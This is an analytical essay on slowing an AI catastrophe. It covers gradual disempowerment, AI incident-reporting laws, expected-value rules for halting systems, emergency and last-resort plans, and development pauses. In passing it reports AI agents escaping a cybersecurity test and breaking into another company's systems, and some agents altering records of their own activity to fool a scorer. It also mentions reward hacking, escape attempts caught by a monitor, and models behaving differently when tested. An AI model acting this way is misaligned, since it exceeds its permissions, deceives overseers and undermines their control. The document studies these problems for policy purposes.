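*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that involves no attack and no moment of failure. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after the people they no longer need, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

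Each replacement can be sensible on its own, and an organisation that refuses to make it may lose to its competitors. The effects also reinforce one another. Companies that employ few people can still lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that gets its revenue from those companies has less to fear from its voters. Some oil-rich states are a partial precedent, because rulers funded by oil don't need to bargain with taxpayers.

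A circuit breaker is a poor defence against this kind of harm. Suppose people's influence over the decisions that affect them shrinks by 5% a year. An alarm that goes off when influence falls by 10% in a year would never sound, even though people would lose half of their influence in about 14 years and three-quarters in about 27. Influence is also much harder to measure than the voltage of a power line, so people would argue about whether it had fallen at all.

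One reply is that people whose AI systems obey them could use those systems to protect their interests, for instance by monitoring officials or bargaining on their behalf. That would help, but people who own more AI would have more protection, and a person can't prevent a general loss of influence by negotiating alone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in charge, and expect more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI. The people doing that work would have real control only if they could understand what they were approving and refuse it.

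Sienicki and Sienicki accept that permanent disempowerment could happen without a disaster. However, handing over authority does not meet their test of permanence, because people may keep the power to take it back or replace the system. Kulveit and colleagues explain how those options could weaken. Their explanation gives a reason to protect the options, but it falls far short of showing that they would vanish everywhere. Most people also have little influence over large institutions today, so it is hard to say where ordinary powerlessness ends and disempowerment begins.

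People would have decades to respond to a gradual loss. But they would struggle to believe the warning and act on it because, as with the 737 MAX, there would never be an obvious moment to start.

### What each limit slows

Friction gives people more time only to the extent that it slows the harm more than it slows them.

| Limit | Effect on the harm | Effect on the response |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and electricity | Restrict how many copies of a large model can run and how fast anyone can train a successor | Help, because authorities can find and switch off a large data centre |
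| Laboratories, factories and robots | Delay weapons and industrial projects by months or years | Delay vaccines and protective equipment too |
| The need for human help | Gives people a chance to refuse or raise the alarm | Makes the response slower, since it needs many more people to cooperate |
| Slow adoption | Keeps down the number of systems that depend on AI | Delays defences, and makes it harder to stop using AI later |
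| Laws and procedures | Delay lawful uses but not attackers | Delay an order to withdraw a product |
| The size and spread of the population | Makes extinction hard but does little to prevent a loss of control | Lets isolated groups survive but makes coordination harder |

Of the physical and social limits that could slow an AI catastrophe, chips and electricity are the strongest because they are slow to produce, hard to hide and easy to switch off. They are less of a limit on small models, which can run on ordinary devices, or on a model that already has all the computers it needs.

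Bureaucracy comes out worse than its reputation as a brake suggests. Suppose an agency takes A months to adopt a new AI system after it becomes available, and B months to withdraw it after somebody discovers a dangerous fault. The fault comes to light F months after the system became available. If F is less than A, the agency hears about it in time and never adopts the system. Otherwise, it uses the dangerous system for

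F + B − A months

An agency that could adopt and withdraw a system instantly would use it for F months. If the slow agency takes equally long over both decisions, A and B cancel, so it also uses the system for F months, and its caution gives it no added protection against a fault that appears late.

| Fault discovered after | Instant agency | 12 months to adopt, 12 to withdraw | 12 months to adopt, 18 to withdraw |
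|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months of exposure | None | None |
| 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 30 months |

Slow procedures therefore protect people well against faults that other users find quickly, but poorly against faults that take years to appear or that an AI conceals. The calculation also counts every month of exposure equally, so it understates the damage from slow procedures if the harm is growing. Slow procedures remove months of exposure at the beginning, when there is least harm, and add months at the end.

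An agency can easily take longer to withdraw an AI system than to adopt it, since by then it may have lost the staff who knew how to do the work without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to concentrate on making society more resilient, but they admit that decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures have left the US government bad at this. An agency that has failed for decades to replace its air traffic control system might take years to adopt an AI system and just as long to remove it.

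## Reporting deadlines, shutdown powers and emergency plans for AI

Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that require AI companies to report serious failures to the government, usually within days. Many failures end sooner. Knight Capital's failure lasted 45 minutes, and OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for less than three days. Reports can still help people learn from a failure and warn others, but stopping a failure in progress requires someone with the power to halt the system and a plan for doing so.

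### What companies must report

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event count:

- a catastrophe in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage
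- a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe (tests designed to provoke such deception don't count)

New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, uses very similar definitions but a shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident from when they determine that it has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that it has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its determination.

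The EU's AI Act has separate rules for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems and those involving the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, as the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidelines. Developers of the general-purpose models must also report, and they can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, sets deadlines by type of harm. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it.

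| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Any other critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
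| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Companies that follow the code must also update the authorities at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

### Why the trigger matters more than the deadline

California's law did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. In August 2026 Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody died or was injured, and nobody has reported damage near $1 billion. The law's clause on deception came closest to applying, because some agents had altered records of their own activity, but those alterations were small trials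 meant to fool a scorer.

A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the state did not intend SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A reporting threshold is reasonable, because officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may miss the important one, but an unauthorised attack by hundreds of agents on an outside company is not trivial. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

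If the law had required companies to report whenever they found their models reaching systems they weren't allowed to use, OpenAI's date of discovery could have been any of three, depending on who had to notice the access and how much they had to understand about it. The agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July.

| What OpenAI knew | Report due in 72 hours | In 5 days | In 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
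| 26 May: around now, a team notices unauthorised internet access | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: an alert leads staff to the test | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 20 July: investigators connect the agents to the break-in | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

If the reporting period began on 20 July, even the 72-hour report would have been due ten days after Hugging Face locked the agents out. If it began on 26 May, California's longer deadline would have fallen on 10 June, the day before OpenAI began training the persistent new model. A report would not have stopped the training by itself, but somebody would have had to explain the activity to people outside the team that noticed it, which nobody did in May.

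Near misses are therefore the best warnings, but the laws mostly leave them out. Under the EU code, companies give data on near misses only as part of the fuller report on an incident that has already done harm. A separate, shorter form for near misses would take companies little effort and give officials much more to learn from, as long as nobody had to investigate each one.

### What a report can achieve

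SB 53 is mainly a way of gathering evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, says that lawmakers who act before they understand the risks may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait leave people exposed. Incident reports should help lawmakers write better rules later. The Carnegie report recommends that California make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

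Public warnings can help other companies find their own incidents sooner. When OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and within days found three incidents. A confidential report to California might not have prompted that search. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it exempts the reports from public records requests. The public gets an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028.

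Officials have good reason to keep a full report secret, since it could teach attackers how to exploit an unfixed flaw. They could still send other developers a short notice describing the weakness without naming the company. Anthropic needed to know only that agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test.

Reports can help contain a failure that is still spreading, but only if it spreads slowly. By the delay formula given earlier, harm that doubles every three days grows twofold in 72 hours and 32-fold in 15 days. If it doubles every day, it grows eightfold in 72 hours and nearly 33,000-fold in 15 days. New York's 72-hour deadline is tolerable for harm that doubles every three days and poor for harm that doubles daily, while California's 15-day deadline is too slow for either unless the 24-hour rule applies. Harm that doubles every hour will usually have stopped growing before any report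 arrives. The deadlines also start only when the company knows something is wrong, and Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks.

### Halting a system under uncertainty

People who receive an alarm about an AI system usually have to act before they know whether it is real. Let

- p be the chance that the alarm is real
- L be the loss if it is real and nobody halts the system
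- C be the cost of halting

If halting prevents the whole loss, the rule for shedding load applies here too, and people should halt when

p × L > C

With p = 0.05, L = 100 and C = 1, the expected loss is 5 from ignoring the alarm and 1 from halting, so the people on duty should halt even though the alarm is 95% likely to be false. They should halt whenever p is above C/L, which here is 1%. Working out this threshold beforehand shortens decision latency, because they then have to judge only whether p is above it.

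False alarms weaken the case for halting by lowering p. Suppose an AI company runs 1,000 tasks, one of which is dangerous, and its monitor flags the dangerous one along with 19 harmless ones. One alarm in 20 is real, so p is 0.05. If a cruder monitor flags the dangerous task along with 199 harmless ones, p falls to 0.005 and the expected loss from ignoring an alarm falls to 0.5. Halting is then no longer worthwhile, even though the danger is the same.

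Staff may also dismiss real warnings as false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that reviewers sometimes did this with flawed training environments, which stayed in use for longer than they should have. If every false halt does further damage k by making staff less responsive, the rule becomes

p × L > C + (1 − p) × k

With the original numbers, halting is still right as long as k, the ratio of a false alarm's reputational damage to its direct cost, is below about 4.2.

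C rises as people depend more on AI. Halting an experiment wastes some computing time, but halting a model that hospitals, banks and power companies all use could injure people. If C rose by 50% a year while p and L stayed the same, C would pass 5 after about four years, and the same alarm would no longer justify a halt. L would probably rise too, since a model with more responsibilities can do more damage. If C and L grow at the same rate, the threshold stays at 1%, but the people deciding may still give C more weight, for the same reasons that grid operators hesitate to shed load.

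Sienicki and Sienicki point out that institutions relying on the same models could fail together, and a shutdown would also disrupt them all at once. If only one institution lost the model, it might manage for a day, for example by borrowing staff from a neighbour, but that wouldn't work if the neighbour had lost the model too.

A partial halt can avoid some of this problem because it costs less. Suppose that cutting a model's internet access costs 0.2 and prevents half the loss. With p at 0.005, a full halt costs more than it saves, but the partial halt saves 0.25 on average, slightly more than its cost. With p at 0.05, the full halt is better. Companies can also lower C in advance by keeping older software running and practising working without the AI.

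The rule has a weakness that matters more than any of these numbers, which is that it assumes halting works. If a halt prevents the loss only with probability e, people should halt when

p × e × L > C

With p = 0.05 and e = 0.1, the expected saving is 0.5, so the halt is no longer worthwhile. Waiting for more evidence may raise p, but e may meanwhile fall as the harm approaches a point of no return. An operator who waits until p is 0.9 saves nothing by halting if e has reached zero. OpenAI's 30-minute rule at least limits how long staff can spend investigating.

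### Who can order a halt

A company that halts its model bears most of the cost of halting, C, but other people may bear most of the loss, L, from a failure. If the company would bear only a tenth of the loss in the example, ignoring the alarm would cost it 0.5 on average, half as much as halting, so it would keep the model running even though society would be better off if it stopped. This is the economic case for giving someone else the power to shut the model down, or for making the company liable for the whole loss.

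California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required companies to maintain a kill switch and undergo yearly outside audits. Its replacement, SB 53, requires neither, according to Mission Local. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. But a kill switch might not have helped much in that case, because OpenAI could already stop its own tests and had let them run.

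The European Commission has more power. It could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, including by recalling models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall suits a fault that persists for months, but it is too slow for a failure that lasts hours, and it can't retrieve weights the developer has already published.

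Officials may also judge badly. They could be too willing to halt a model, because they don't lose revenue when it stops but may be blamed if it causes a disaster. They also depend on the company for most of what they know about p. An automatic limit agreed in advance, like those that trigger trading halts, avoids some of these difficulties because nobody has to argue for a halt during the emergency. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and lawmakers could require them to include the conditions under which a system stops.

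### Emergency plans

In July 2025 RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study of what governments and companies would need if an AI system escaped human control. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Experts did not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs were best. Detection relied mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and models may behave differently in tests. Containment might not work at all if a system gained control of significant resources before anyone detected it.

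Somani and colleagues recommended a shared definition of loss of control, protocols for passing warnings upwards, regular exercises, whistleblower protections, and quick, flexible containment measures. They also suggested that governments consider mandatory reporting, which some have now adopted. But the new laws set thresholds for reporting an incident to the government, which still has to decide how to respond.

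Exercises can reveal such gaps cheaply. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible. The same need arose on a smaller scale in the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI did not realise until a week after the lockout that the agents were its own. A government that did not know who was responsible might wrongly blame a foreign state and retaliate against it.

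China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. It is a weak sign, because a listing doesn't show that anyone has trained staff or decided who may shut down which systems. The Future Society (2026) reported, as one finding from a roundtable in Athens, that response capacity "exists on paper only".

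Gruetzemacher (2026) likewise finds that researchers have written a great deal about preventing a loss of control and very little about what to do afterwards. Gruetzemacher's proposed framework separates response, which means containing the system and removing the threat, from resilience, which means preparing infrastructure and institutions to withstand it. Resilience doesn't depend on anyone acting quickly. For example, if a hospital can work without AI for a week, the people fighting a rogue system can switch off the hospital's AI for that long.

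### Last-resort measures

Switching off one company's computers would not stop a dangerous AI that had already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures with global reach that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

| Measure | How it might help | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
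| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions at high altitude | Could damage the electronics and power supplies the AI needs | Very uncertain effect, severe damage to infrastructure people need, and a risk of nuclear war |
| Shutting down the global internet | Could slow the AI's spread and stop its copies from coordinating | Very hard to do, unlikely to be complete, and disrupts essential services |
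| Specialised AI built to hunt the rogue system | Could be more precise than the other two | Speculative, and could itself get out of control |

Vermeer concluded that none of these is likely to be reliable, that countries need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that the lack of good countermeasures makes prevention more important. Other countries could mistake the nuclear option for the start of a nuclear attack on them. It could also leave people worse off against the AI, because they would have destroyed their own communications and computers, while an AI with protected equipment or backups would recover.

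The shutdown rule gives the same answer. Suppose a measure would do half as much damage as the catastrophe, so that C is half of L, and has a 40% chance of working. The chance that the threat is real would have to exceed 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, so even complete certainty about the threat could not justify the measure. It could be justified only if its chance of working were above 50%.

These conclusions apply only to the worst case. Vermeer deliberately left out non-technical measures and local ones, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. Both kinds are much cheaper and could work well if people used them before the AI spread, which is another reason to decide early who has the authority to order them.

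### AI agents as first responders

Automation could shorten the response more than any reporting deadline. The software engineer Boris Tane argues that AI agents should respond first when a company's software fails and wake a person only for problems they can't solve. Tane has started a company based on this idea. The case is strong for routine faults, because an agent can read thousands of log entries before an engineer can get to a laptop.

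Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some companies to let AI agents repair faults, and expects this to work in many cases. The worry is about faults the agents can't fix. To repair anything, they need permission to change live systems without asking. They may try several repairs, make the fault worse each time and call a person only afterwards, if at all. That person then has to understand the original fault, the agents' changes and the behaviour of the agents themselves, which may still be attempting repairs.

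An example shows how automation can look good on average and still make the worst cases worse. Suppose an engineer takes 60 minutes to fix any fault. An agent fixes 90% of faults in two minutes, but in the other 10% it spends half an hour making things worse, and the engineer then needs three hours. The average repair takes

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (30 + 180) ≈ 23 minutes

which is less than half as long as before. But if the response window is two hours, the engineer working alone always finishes in time, while the company with the agent misses the deadline in one case out of ten. A manager who looked only at average repair times would conclude that the agent had made the company safer.

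People make failed repairs too, as Knight Capital's engineers did, but agents can make more changes before anyone looks, and their behaviour is harder to predict. Hochstein thinks models will become harder to reason about as they become more capable, and uses the Hugging Face attack as an example of agents pursuing a goal in a way no sensible colleague would.

Stopping a system takes much less judgement than repairing it. After its own incidents, Anthropic installed an automatic classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test. It blocks the attempted action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm loses the company one test run. In an emergency, a company could similarly let its agents isolate a faulty server at once but leave risky repairs to people. It should also alert a person when an agent starts work, cap the number of repairs an agent may attempt,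 and keep a way to switch off all the agents together. These limits would lose some of the time that Tane hopes to save, mostly on faults where a few extra minutes don't matter.

### Slowing development to gain time

AI companies can also gain time to respond by developing new models more slowly. Several did so for short periods in 2026. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, during which it flagged problems in over 10% of the environments. In August, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security, as Fortune (2026) reported.

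On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

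In its December response to Amodei, the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The delay would therefore do very little to lengthen the response window. A small effect is plausible because competitors keep working and Anthropic continues its own research, so much of the lost ground can be made up later.

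It could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to shorten its response time. Noticing its next incident within an hour instead of after months would matter far more than adding two or three days to the window. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether the company uses the time this way.

The 14-day wait works differently because it applies to every new model. It restores some of the friction that internal use otherwise avoids. How much it helps depends on the tests Anthropic runs in those 14 days. If each day of testing has a 10% chance of exposing a serious problem, two weeks of testing will expose it 77% of the time. If the daily chance is 1%, because the model behaves well when its input looks like a test, the figure is only 13%.

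A wait before each new model could also slow the pace of research, whereas a single delay only moves the starting date. If a company produced a new frontier model every 60 days and could not make progress without the latest one, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by 23%. Real research depends less on the newest model, so the effect would be smaller. But a slower pace would still give people more time between the first warning signs and the danger, when they most need it.

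As with releasing weights, waiting achieves more if competitors wait too. Anthropic had said in August that the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way for companies to slow down together. If all the leading developers had paused for the same six weeks, dangerous capabilities might have been delayed by weeks instead of days. The developers would have needed a way to check that nobody was training in secret, and governments willing to let competitors make such an agreement.
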